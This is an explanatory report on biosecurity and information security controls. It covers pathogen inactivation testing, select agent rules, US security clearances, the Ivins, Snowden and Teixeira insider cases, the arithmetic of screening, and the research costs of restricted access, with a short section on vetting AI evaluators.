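After irradiating each batch, Dugway staff tried to grow bacteria from a small part of it. If nothing grew, they treated the whole batch as dead. But this kind of test can easily miss a few survivors. Suppose that ten live spores remain, scattered at random, and a laboratory tests 5% of the batch. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. The review also found that defence laboratories had no common, validated standard for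 how much radiation to use or how to test the result. When investigators retested the batches still in storage at Dugway, about half contained live spores.

Stricter vetting of Dugway's staff would not have helped, because nobody was trying to steal or misuse anything. Once Dugway wrongly judged that the spores were dead, every other control, including transfer approvals, background checks and locked rooms, no longer applied. Investigators suspected that a similar mistake caused the SARS infections in Beijing.

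The regulations now treat a select agent as inactivated only if the laboratory has used a validated procedure and a test has confirmed that no live agent remains. The scientist in charge signs a certificate, and a copy goes with every shipment. The responsible official reviews the procedure each year and investigates any failure. These requirements close much of the gap, but the laboratory that wants to send the material still issues the certificate. CDC proposed further rules on inactivation in January 2024 and postponed them to a separate regulation, which had not come into force by August 2026.

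### Can a list catch an engineered pathogen?

Someone could use genetic engineering to make a harmless microbe dangerous or to build a virus that has no name, and a list of named organisms would not cover either one.

The agencies have responded mainly by defining some entries by genetic sequence, the order of the chemical units in DNA or RNA. The rules cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory cannot avoid them by ordering the DNA instead of the virus. They also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents. The entry for the 1918 influenza virus applies to reconstructed viruses that can replicate and contain any portion of the coding regions of all eight of its gene segments. The entry for cone snail toxins is a pattern of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in which several positions can vary. It therefore covers a family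 of related molecules, including ones that nobody has made yet.

The select agent list can also cover combinations of genetic sequences. SARS-CoV-2 is not a select agent, but since November 2021 the list has included versions of it deliberately given the genes that make the original SARS virus more harmful. Making one is also a restricted experiment.

These definitions make it much harder to escape the rules by changing a few letters of a known genome. They help less with something truly new, because each is based on an agent that officials already know to be dangerous. Biologists often cannot tell from a sequence alone what an unfamiliar organism will do to people. The NIH Guidelines require a laboratory to judge the risk of an unlisted organism, but the select agent rules do not require registration for an organism outside the listed definitions, even if the laboratory's scientists suspect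 it is dangerous.

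## How do security clearances and need-to-know work?

Information is harder to contain than a vial in a laboratory, because anyone who has read a document can remember and repeat what it says. Governments therefore put much of their effort into deciding who may read classified documents. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. In the United States, clearances rest mainly on presidential orders. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) covers the classified information itself, and *Executive Order 12968* (1995, since amended) covers who may have access to it.

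### Three levels of expected damage

An official with the authority to classify information chooses one of three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons or intelligence sources, and the government must own it, control it or have commissioned it.

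The classification level is therefore a forecast of the damage that disclosure would cause. No number of deaths or dollars separates serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, and two careful officials can grade the same report differently. Biologists base an organism's risk group largely on illness that doctors have seen, whereas a classifying official has to guess what a foreign government would do with a document it has not read. If the document stays secret, nobody finds out whether the guess was right.

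Many documents take their classification level from their sources. An analyst who summarises a Secret passage must mark her summary Secret, even though she has no authority to classify anything herself. If an official classified the original passage wrongly, later reports can repeat the mistake for years.

### Why a Top Secret clearance opens no particular file

Under a 2009 White House order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. A need-to-know means that they require that specific information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function".

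Suppose a naval analyst who studies Russian submarines has a Top Secret clearance. She asks a colleague for a Top Secret report on North Korean missile fuel. She is eligible and has signed the nondisclosure agreement, but her work on submarines doesn't require the report, so the colleague should refuse. If her manager moves her to a missile team next month, the colleague can give her the same report without a new investigation.

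The 1995 White House order requires anyone who holds classified information to confirm that the next reader is eligible and needs it, and to challenge requests that seem poorly justified. This puts the decision with someone who knows the file. But that person may be busy or may trust a friend too easily, and on a shared computer network there may be nobody to ask. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who leaked secrets, had clearances and collected files that their jobs did not require.

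### From questionnaire to decision

An agency or approved contractor has to request a clearance for a job that needs one, because people cannot apply themselves. The candidate completes a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests, and consents to checks of bank, credit and travel records. Investigators compare the answers with official records. They may also interview employers, neighbours, friends and family, according to *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), written by someone who spent nearly 30 years in US intelligence. The CIA also requires a polygraph test.

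A trained official called an adjudicator makes the decision. The criteria are in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as the head of government vetting. The thirteen guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and preference for another country
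- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and psychological conditions
- finances, alcohol, drugs and crime
- handling of protected information, use of information technology, and outside activities.

The adjudicator weighs these against the applicant's life as a whole, which officials call the whole-person concept. The adjudicator considers factors such as how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time, and whether it leaves them open to blackmail. Suppose the submarine analyst has a brother in a country whose spies target Americans. The adjudicator would ask how close they are, what he does for a living, and whether her ties to the United States are strong enough to settle any conflict of loyalty. Deliberately concealing her brother could well hurt her application more than the relationship itself, because it would raise doubts about her honesty.

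The adjudicator resolves any remaining doubt against the applicant. In the FBI check for select agents, by contrast, people pass unless the search finds something on a fixed list. A clearance investigation can pick up warning signs that no such list would contain, but it depends more on the adjudicator's judgement and probably turns away some people who would have been safe.

An applicant who is denied a clearance receives written reasons, as far as security allows, and may reply, appear in person and bring a lawyer. The 1995 White House order also allows an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can make the final decision personally, or withdraw parts of this procedure to protect secrets. But an agency's decision that somebody does not need access is "conclusive", and the order offers no appeal against it.

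### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. If an employee ran up serious debts soon after one review, the security office might not find out until the next unless somebody reported them. Under continuous vetting, computers search criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment and send an alert when something relevant appears, and an official then decides whether it matters.

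Continuous vetting should catch an arrest much sooner, but it won't catch a change of loyalty that leaves no record. It is also unclear how well officials deal with the alerts. Companies have pressed the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, for more data on this (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Congress's audit office, GAO, checked the clearance data of seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 86% of the data on continuous vetting inaccurate or incomplete.

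### Four million people and a seven-month wait

A Government Accountability Office witness told Congress in February 2026 that more than four million people hold US security clearances, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. DefenseScoop reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carried out about 426,400 investigations for Secret clearances and 142,800 for Top Secret in fiscal year 2025. By comparison, fewer than 9,000 people are approved to work with select agents.

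As of early 2025, the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114. This average leaves out the slowest tenth, so some people waited much longer. GAO also found that much of the data that Congress and the public received between 2020 and 2024 understated how long the process took.

The wait may have shortened since. ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that the backlog of initial investigations fell by 65% between the beginning of 2025 and January 2026, to about 100,000 cases. It had peaked at 725,000 in April 2018. DCSA also hopes that AI will help. In DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, an official describes software that makes very small decisions and passes the results to a human. "Months to hours" is the agency's own claim. The Defense Department had planned to finish the new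 computer system for vetting in 2019, but it is now due in 2027 or 2028.

Clearance delays still affect hiring. In September 2026, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had roughly 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance while it tried to rebuild its workforce (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Agencies can fill posts sooner by granting interim access before an investigation ends, but this lets people see secrets before they have been fully vetted.

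The number of applicants the government refuses is harder to establish. Even a reliable denial rate would leave out people employers had already screened out, as with the FBI check for select agents.

### Compartments and cleared buildings

The government puts some secrets in a compartment, a body of information with its own access list, because it considers even a Top Secret clearance and need-to-know too weak to protect them. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, while special access programmes protect other material, such as a new weapon. The analyst may have to pass extra checks and sign another agreement before a security officer adds her to the list. A colleague who has the same clearance but is not on the list cannot join discussions of the material.

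The 2009 White House order lets only a few senior officials create special access programmes. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. They must also keep the number of programmes to an absolute minimum and review each one every year. Compartments limit how much a single disloyal employee can take, but they also keep apart people who could help each other, as scientists on the Manhattan Project complained.

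A company that does classified work needs a facility clearance as well as cleared staff. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines whether foreign owners could influence it, and its senior managers must have clearances. To keep classified documents on its premises, the company also needs approved storage and computers.

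DCSA recorded 815 security violations from more than 4,600 reviews of contractors in fiscal year 2025 (Collins, 2026, *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*). Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. Most of these were probably accidents. The figures would not include a spy who copied files unnoticed.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

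Nuclear secrets follow a different rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. People often call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has removed it from the category. No official has to predict the damage first.

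The government holds that the rule applies even to someone who works out a weapon design from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule can bind a person who never had access to government secrets. The Department of Energy uses the same thirteen guidelines as other agencies to decide which of its staff and contractors may handle classified matter and nuclear material.

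### How secrets expire, and why too many exist

An official who classifies information must also set a date or event for declassifying it. The standard limit is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them, such as those that would identify a spy or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document earlier and can appeal a refusal to a panel of officials from several departments. Leaked information stays classified, so an employee who finds a Secret cable in a newspaper must still treat it as Secret.

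On paper, the 2009 White House order favours openness. Officials with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and those unsure of the level must choose the lower one. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Readers who think a document is classified at the wrong level are expected to challenge it, and officials who knowingly misclassify information can be penalised.

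Officials have an incentive to overclassify despite these rules. One who leaves a damaging document unmarked may be blamed when it gets out, while one who marks a harmless page Secret seldom faces consequences. Official reviews have criticised overclassification for decades. In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government kept far too much secret. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that excessive classification discouraged agencies from sharing intelligence. That same year a senior Pentagon official told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was classified at too high a level or did not need to be classified at all. President Obama signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

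The Pentagon official's figure was a guess based on experience. To measure over-classification, independent reviewers would have to regrade a large random sample of documents, and they would have to predict the harm from disclosure, just as the original officials did.

### Should AI staff and model evaluators need clearances?

Some AI evaluation already takes place under these controls. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards. Anyone who uses classified information in such a test must meet the three conditions for access.

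Some dangers are hard to test for without classified information. A tester who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon needs to know the correct answer to judge the model's, and that answer is Restricted Data. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, described a partial solution. Government experts drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level they could share with the company, and Anthropic's engineers used it to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations without needing to see weapon designs.

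The government has so far offered to help AI developers vet their staff, which falls well short of requiring clearances. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for much more in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, including security clearances and strict separation of information inside AI laboratories.

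The main argument for clearances is that they help protect against espionage. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to defend themselves against foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A private employer can check references and court records, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts. Cleared employees can also receive classified warnings about attacks on their company. Agencies must normally accept one another's findings, so an evaluator with a single clearance could avoid separate vetting by every government body she works with.

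Citizenship is a serious obstacle. The 1995 White House order generally reserves eligibility for US citizens. A foreign employee with special expertise can receive limited access to a particular project if there are compelling reasons and investigators can check the person's previous ten years. Even then, the employee may see only information that the United States would release to the employee's own country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict clearance rule would bar some of them from their own work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recounts press reports that officials had suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but that industry objections kept the ban out of a June executive order.

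The time it takes to get a clearance is another obstacle for evaluators. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *View*. Clearances took an average of 206 days in 2025, so an evaluator who started the process when a model arrived would typically still be waiting almost six months after its public release. Only people who already had clearances could take part, and they may not be the ones who know most about AI.

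The legal definitions also fit AI models badly. Under the 2009 order, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or had produced, and a model that a company trains for its own customers normally meets none of these tests. Need-to-know also requires a governmental function, so a university researcher who wants to study deception in a model for a journal article would not have it unless the government adopted her project.

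Clearances can also make an evaluator less independent. The agency that approves her can later withdraw its approval, and the agreement she signs may stop her from publishing what she finds. The White House keeps secret its framework for assessing the cyber risks of advanced models. Semafor reports that AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, though its columnist thinks the government has good reason to hide what it learns about offensive cyber capabilities. Evaluators with clearances could check such a framework, but the public would have to trust their findings.

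In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose vetting people according to the risk of their role, under published rules, so that US companies can keep recruiting abroad. They are most concerned about foreign employees who handle unreleased models, weights or dangerous-capability tests, since a test on biological or nuclear weapons could reveal controlled information to the person running it. Role-based vetting seems to suit most AI staff better than a full clearance, which makes most sense for the few who must compare a model's answers with actual weapons secrets.

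## What did insiders with full access show about vetting?

Vetting is supposed to keep out people who would misuse the access an institution properly gives them, but it passed the three men in the best-documented recent American cases. Bruce Ivins was the army microbiologist whom the US government blames for the anthrax letters of 2001. Edward Snowden copied a vast number of secret files while working for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a young airman, shared secret documents with an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Officials later reviewed what each man's employers had known about him.

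### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) named Ivins as the sole culprit. He had died of an overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the case against him.

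Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He made and looked after a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029 and could work alone at night in the rooms where the laboratory kept it.

Investigators traced the letters to this flask through genetics. When they grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest because of mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of the mutations and ran them on more than a thousand samples of the same strain sent in by laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to Ivins's flask. They then looked into everyone who could have had access to its contents, including people at two other laboratories that had received some from Ivins, and ruled out everyone but him.

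The rest of the case was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone late at night just before each mailing, which he did not usually do before or afterwards, and he could not give investigators a good reason. His vaccine programme was in trouble until the attacks revived it. He also used to drive long distances to post letters and parcels, often under a false name.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee accepted that the evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, which made the link weaker than prosecutors had claimed. This doesn't clear Ivins, because the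 government relied on much more than genetics. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and some of his colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder without anyone noticing.

The evidence about Ivins's vetting holds whether or not he posted the letters. After he died, a federal judge authorised a panel of nine, mostly psychiatrists, to study his medical records. The panel found that he had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978 and that his problems should have disqualified him from the Secret clearance he needed to start at the laboratory in 1980, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. His employers never learned of this history because he left it off his medical forms and background investigators did not follow up the clues he did give them, according to CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher*. Lawfare reports that the panel also concluded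 that only his committal to hospital in July 2008 prevented a mass shooting.

The panel had the benefit of hindsight, since its members knew what the government said Ivins had done, and they had psychiatric records that a security officer would never have seen. A critic in The Hospitalist pointed out that most of the panel's behavioural experts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists, and that professional guidelines warn of bias when psychologists mix clinical and police roles. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists. If they are right, an employer could not identify the next attacker from a list of personality traits.

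The people around Ivins had seen some of his difficulties. In emails to a former colleague in 2000 and 2001, he described paranoid and delusional thoughts. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests that relatives and co-workers may have been reluctant to report him, that his superiors may not have known he was seeking help, and that the FBI may have avoided a formal review of his clearance so as not to alert him. Ivins had attracted suspicion as early as 2004, but the Army did not revoke his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. Investigators who want to watch a suspect have a reason to leave his access in place, whereas a safety officer would want to remove it.

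Ivins also passed a polygraph test in 2002. After he became the main suspect, examiners looked at the charts again and decided that he had used tricks to beat the test.

The FBI check for select agents did not exist in 2001. Ivins must have passed it later, because he kept working with anthrax for years, and before July 2008 he had no conviction or committal for it to find. Until 2009 the military did not have to repeat its own background checks on Fort Detrick staff regularly, according to CBS News. That year the laboratory also stopped most of its research to count its stock, and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records. The suitability assessments and peer reporting required of Tier 1 laboratories since the 2012 revision are closer to the kind of vetting that might have caught Ivins, but they depend on what people are willing to say about themselves and one another.

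### Edward Snowden and the NSA's files

Snowden joined the CIA in 2006, passed its background investigation and polygraph, and later worked at the NSA as an employee of outside contractors. At an NSA site in Hawaii he was a systems administrator. Administrators can often open and move other teams' files because they have to repair, back up and transfer them. NSA administrators could also use removable drives, which the agency blocked for most staff. Snowden reportedly collected files with a common program that follows links and copies whatever it finds. The Hawaii site did not yet have the newer software that might have flagged this. Nobody checked whether he needed the files, because an administrator could reach them without asking the people who held them.

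The main official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which followed a two-year inquiry. It describes an employee whose managers had repeatedly spoken to him about his behaviour, and who began copying files in bulk in the summer of 2012, about two weeks after he was reprimanded for a quarrel over computer updates. A government review reportedly found that the contractor that reinvestigated him in 2011 had not verified his account of an earlier security violation and had interviewed few people beyond his mother and girlfriend.

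The NSA did not catch Snowden. In May 2013 he told his supervisors he needed medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong, where he met the journalists. He revealed his own name that June, after the first articles had appeared. The US government has charged him under the Espionage Act, but he lives in Russia and has never stood trial.

Much of the committee's account is in dispute:

- The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) puts the number of documents he took at an estimated 1.5 million. That is an estimate of what he copied, and the journalists received far fewer.
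- The committee claimed that he has had contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow. Snowden denies cooperating with them and says that he took no documents to Russia. The published version of the review blacks out much of the evidence.
- Snowden says that he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors before he went to the press. The NSA has said that it found only one relevant email, a question about legal authorities.
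- He denies stealing passwords. The NSA told Congress in 2014 that a civilian employee had typed his password into Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it.

Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, called the committee's three-page summary "aggressively dishonest" in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. For example, the summary claimed that Snowden had never earned a high school equivalency certificate, but state records showed that he had. Gellman was writing in September 2016, when the full review was still classified. Both he and the committee, which was supposed to supervise the NSA, had a stake in the dispute. The two sides disagree mostly about Snowden's character, his motives and the damage he did. Neither denies that a contractor with administrator's rights copied a very large number of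 files without the agency noticing.

Snowden's motive was also hard to screen for. He says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, went beyond what Congress had authorised. An employee who comes to object to his employer's actions may have no debts or foreign contacts for investigators to find.

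After the leak, the NSA announced that it would require two people to take part when administrators copied data to removable drives, and that it would cut the number of administrators. Three years later, the House Intelligence Committee still thought the agency had not done enough to prevent another huge leak. The Pentagon's inspector general also found in 2016 that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. That August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret files home for about 20 years, including after the new rules came in.

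### Jack Teixeira and the Discord leak

Teixeira was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard, a part-time reserve force, at a base in Massachusetts. He needed a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried Top Secret material, but his job did not require him to read it.

He had received the clearance in 2021. Three years earlier, his school had suspended him over remarks about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of them. When he applied again, he argued that the police should trust him because the government had put him in a position of trust.

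Teixeira began by typing out secret material for friends on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. Later he posted photographs of printed documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Members of the group passed on some of the photographs, which had reached newspapers by April 2023. The FBI identified him within days, using Discord's billing records and government logs of the documents he had opened.

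Teixeira's supervisors had several chances to stop him sooner. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that a supervisor had seen him writing a note while looking at intelligence in the late summer of 2022, but nobody checked the note. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that his superiors ordered him to stop exploring intelligence that his job did not require. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading such intelligence again.

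A few people in the unit knew about most of this and deliberately did not give security officials the full story, because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had spoken up, security officials would probably have restricted his access and ended the leak several months earlier. The unit had also blurred its own rules by giving network staff intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which made it harder to tell an airman that he shouldn't be curious about the intelligence. He could spend hours unsupervised on night shifts, and nobody monitored what people printed.

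The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for failing to stop Teixeira, as MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports. It relieved the wing commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and took the intelligence group off its mission. The Air Force also changed how it controls access to data, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*, and the Pentagon told its organisations to appoint officials to track Top Secret documents and to work on detecting electronic devices in secure rooms. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six charges, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. A court-martial added a dishonourable discharge in 2025.

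### Where the checks gave way

| | Ivins | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting before entry | Missed his psychiatric history | Passed him; a later reinvestigation was incomplete | Passed him despite a school suspension over violent remarks |
| Behaviour after entry | Troubled emails, unusual hours alone | Quarrels with managers | Taking notes, reading outside his job |
| Technical limits on copying | None that would stop someone growing a trace of the spores | Weak for administrators | Weak for anything on paper |
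| Colleagues' reports | Little reached security staff | Managers treated his conduct as an office dispute | Supervisors withheld the full story |
| How he came to light | Genetic tracing, years later | He named himself | The documents spread online |

A better background investigation could have found more in Ivins's case than in the others, including decades of psychiatric treatment. But a stricter rule about such treatment might have backfired, because people who expect to lose their jobs for seeing a psychiatrist may stop seeing one or, like Ivins, leave it off the form. Current clearance guidelines tell adjudicators not to hold counselling by itself against an applicant, which makes it less risky to be honest but also lets more troubled people through.

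Watching people after they start work probably offered a better chance of stopping Snowden and Teixeira. Both did things that their superiors noticed before or during the copying. But a quarrel about software updates is ordinary in any office and looks like a warning only in hindsight. To find out how useful such signs are, researchers would have to count the employees who quarrel with a manager and never leak anything, and hardly anyone makes that count.

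The investigation of the anthrax letters shows that a false alarm can harm an innocent person. Before they turned to Ivins, investigators spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick. Many people had reported him to the FBI. He knew how someone might spread anthrax by post, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used to treat it. The Department of Justice later accepted that he had been taking the drug for a persistent infection, and that he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's flask. In 2008 the government paid about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. Teixeira's supervisors were wrong to keep quiet, but their fear that officials would overreact had some basis.

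Technical limits do not require anybody to judge a colleague's character. If the network had blocked Teixeira from opening reports his job did not require, it would not have mattered whether his supervisors spoke up. A rule that two people must be present in a laboratory at night has the same advantage. Logs are weaker, because they only help if someone reads them in time. Records of Ivins's hours and Teixeira's reading existed during the events, and investigators used them afterwards to build a case.

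### When do people turn?

The three cases are famous because the checks failed, so they are weak evidence of how common such cases are. The US military's personnel security research centre has studied a much larger group, the Americans publicly known to have spied on their own country. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, explains that the government set up the centre because of John Walker, a navy cryptographer who betrayed his service for 20 years. His arrest was one of 11 the FBI made for espionage in 1985.

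Walker had been in the navy for about 12 years and was short of money when he first sold secrets to the Soviet Union. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling its secrets in 1985, after a costly divorce. In both cases the original investigators could not have found the motive, because it did not exist yet. Studies of convicted spies generally find that most took the job honestly and began spying later, often during a personal crisis or after a grievance.

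The exact share is hard to establish because researchers have to rely on confessions, interviews and court records to work out when a motive arose, and a spy hoping for a lighter sentence may well say that he ran into money trouble. The studies also cover only people who were caught.

A minority of insiders meant harm from the start. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked for Cuba there until 2001. Screening sometimes catches such people. Glenn Shriver took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to the CIA, whose vetting exposed him before he was hired. But screening applicants could not have stopped Walker or Ames, who began spying after they were hired. Repeating the screening helps only if it can detect what earlier screening missed, and Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was working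 for Moscow.

### The arithmetic of screening

An invented example shows how screening works when dangerous people are rare. Suppose 5,000 people apply for access to something hazardous, of whom 5 (1 in 1,000) are malicious and 4,995 are honest. The screen catches 60% of the malicious applicants and rejects 5% of the honest ones.

The screen stops 3 malicious applicants (60% of 5) and admits the other 2. It also rejects about 250 honest people (5% of 4,995). Only 3 of the roughly 253 people it rejects, or about 1 in 84, meant any harm, so a rejection is very weak evidence against the person rejected.

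The screen still reduces the share of malicious people, from 1 in 1,000 before screening to about 1 in 2,400 among the 4,747 or so it admits. But when misuse could be catastrophic, the people running the scheme need to know how likely it is that any malicious person gets through. If the screen has an independent 60% chance of catching each of the five, the chance that it catches them all is 0.6 to the power of 5, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance that at least one gets in.

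Making the screen stricter has limited benefit because it also rejects many more honest applicants. Suppose a stricter version catches 80% of malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 15% of honest ones. It would stop one more malicious person and turn away about 500 more honest people. The National Research Council made a similar calculation for polygraph tests in 2003, in which a test strict enough to catch 8 of 10 spies among 10,000 employees would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees.

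The example so far assumes that people's intentions don't change after they apply. If 1 in 1,000 of the honest people admitted develops bad intentions during their career, that adds about 5 insiders to the 2 the screen missed. A perfect screen would have kept out only those 2, because the other 5 were honest when they applied.

These numbers are made up, and real rates of malice may be far lower. Publicly known American spies since 1947 number in the low hundreds, although millions of people have held clearances. A lower rate means fewer malicious insiders, but the screen still rejects about 5% of honest applicants, so a larger share of its rejections are mistakes. The error rates are also hard to measure, since an employer seldom learns what a rejected applicant would have done.

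An institution that screens people therefore has to assume that some of those it approves are dangerous or will become so. It can limit what each person can do, for instance by giving people only the files or samples their current task needs, requiring a second person for the riskiest steps, and ending access when a project ends. These measures work on people who lied at the start and on people who became dangerous later, without anyone having to tell the two apart. Because a mistaken approval then does less damage, the institution can also screen more leniently and turn away fewer honest people.

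The same holds for trusted-access programmes, where AI developers give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards or greater capability than the public gets. Anthropic has already had to deal with unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, one of its restricted models. A developer can restrict and monitor its approved users only while it keeps the weights on its own servers.

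## What do secrecy and restricted access cost science?

Restricting people to the files or samples that their current task requires also limits what an honest scientist can discover, check or combine with a colleague's work. This loss is hard to measure because there is no record of the experiments that scientists would otherwise have run. Two studies have estimated part of it, one for pathogen research and one for wartime patents. For the Manhattan Project and for intelligence, the evidence comes mostly from memoirs and an official inquiry, which can show how secrecy does harm but not how much.

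### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the US laws of 2001 and 2002 tightened control of select agents. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the US funding for the research. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

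Some scientists had feared that researchers would leave the field, or that a few registered institutions would become gatekeepers. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that neither happened. The number of papers rose, new authors arrived faster, and more institutions worked together. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) suggests that some of them were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

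The largest change was in the number of papers per million dollars. The last column below is simple arithmetic on the published figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues described a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. However, the cost per paper also rose by about half for *Klebsiella*, a control that the new laws did not cover, so something else must have contributed. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

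Even these lower figures may be too high. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding just as it tightened the rules, and some of that money probably went into work that produces few papers, such as developing a vaccine. *Klebsiella* research is unlikely to have had the same surge in funding, so using it as a control does not remove this problem. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports that the team also could not match grants to particular papers. Morse adds that laboratory animals had become more expensive, that the study ignored the type of research being done, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. His objections are sound, although he is hardly neutral, since he worked for CDC, which enforces the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed their first version.

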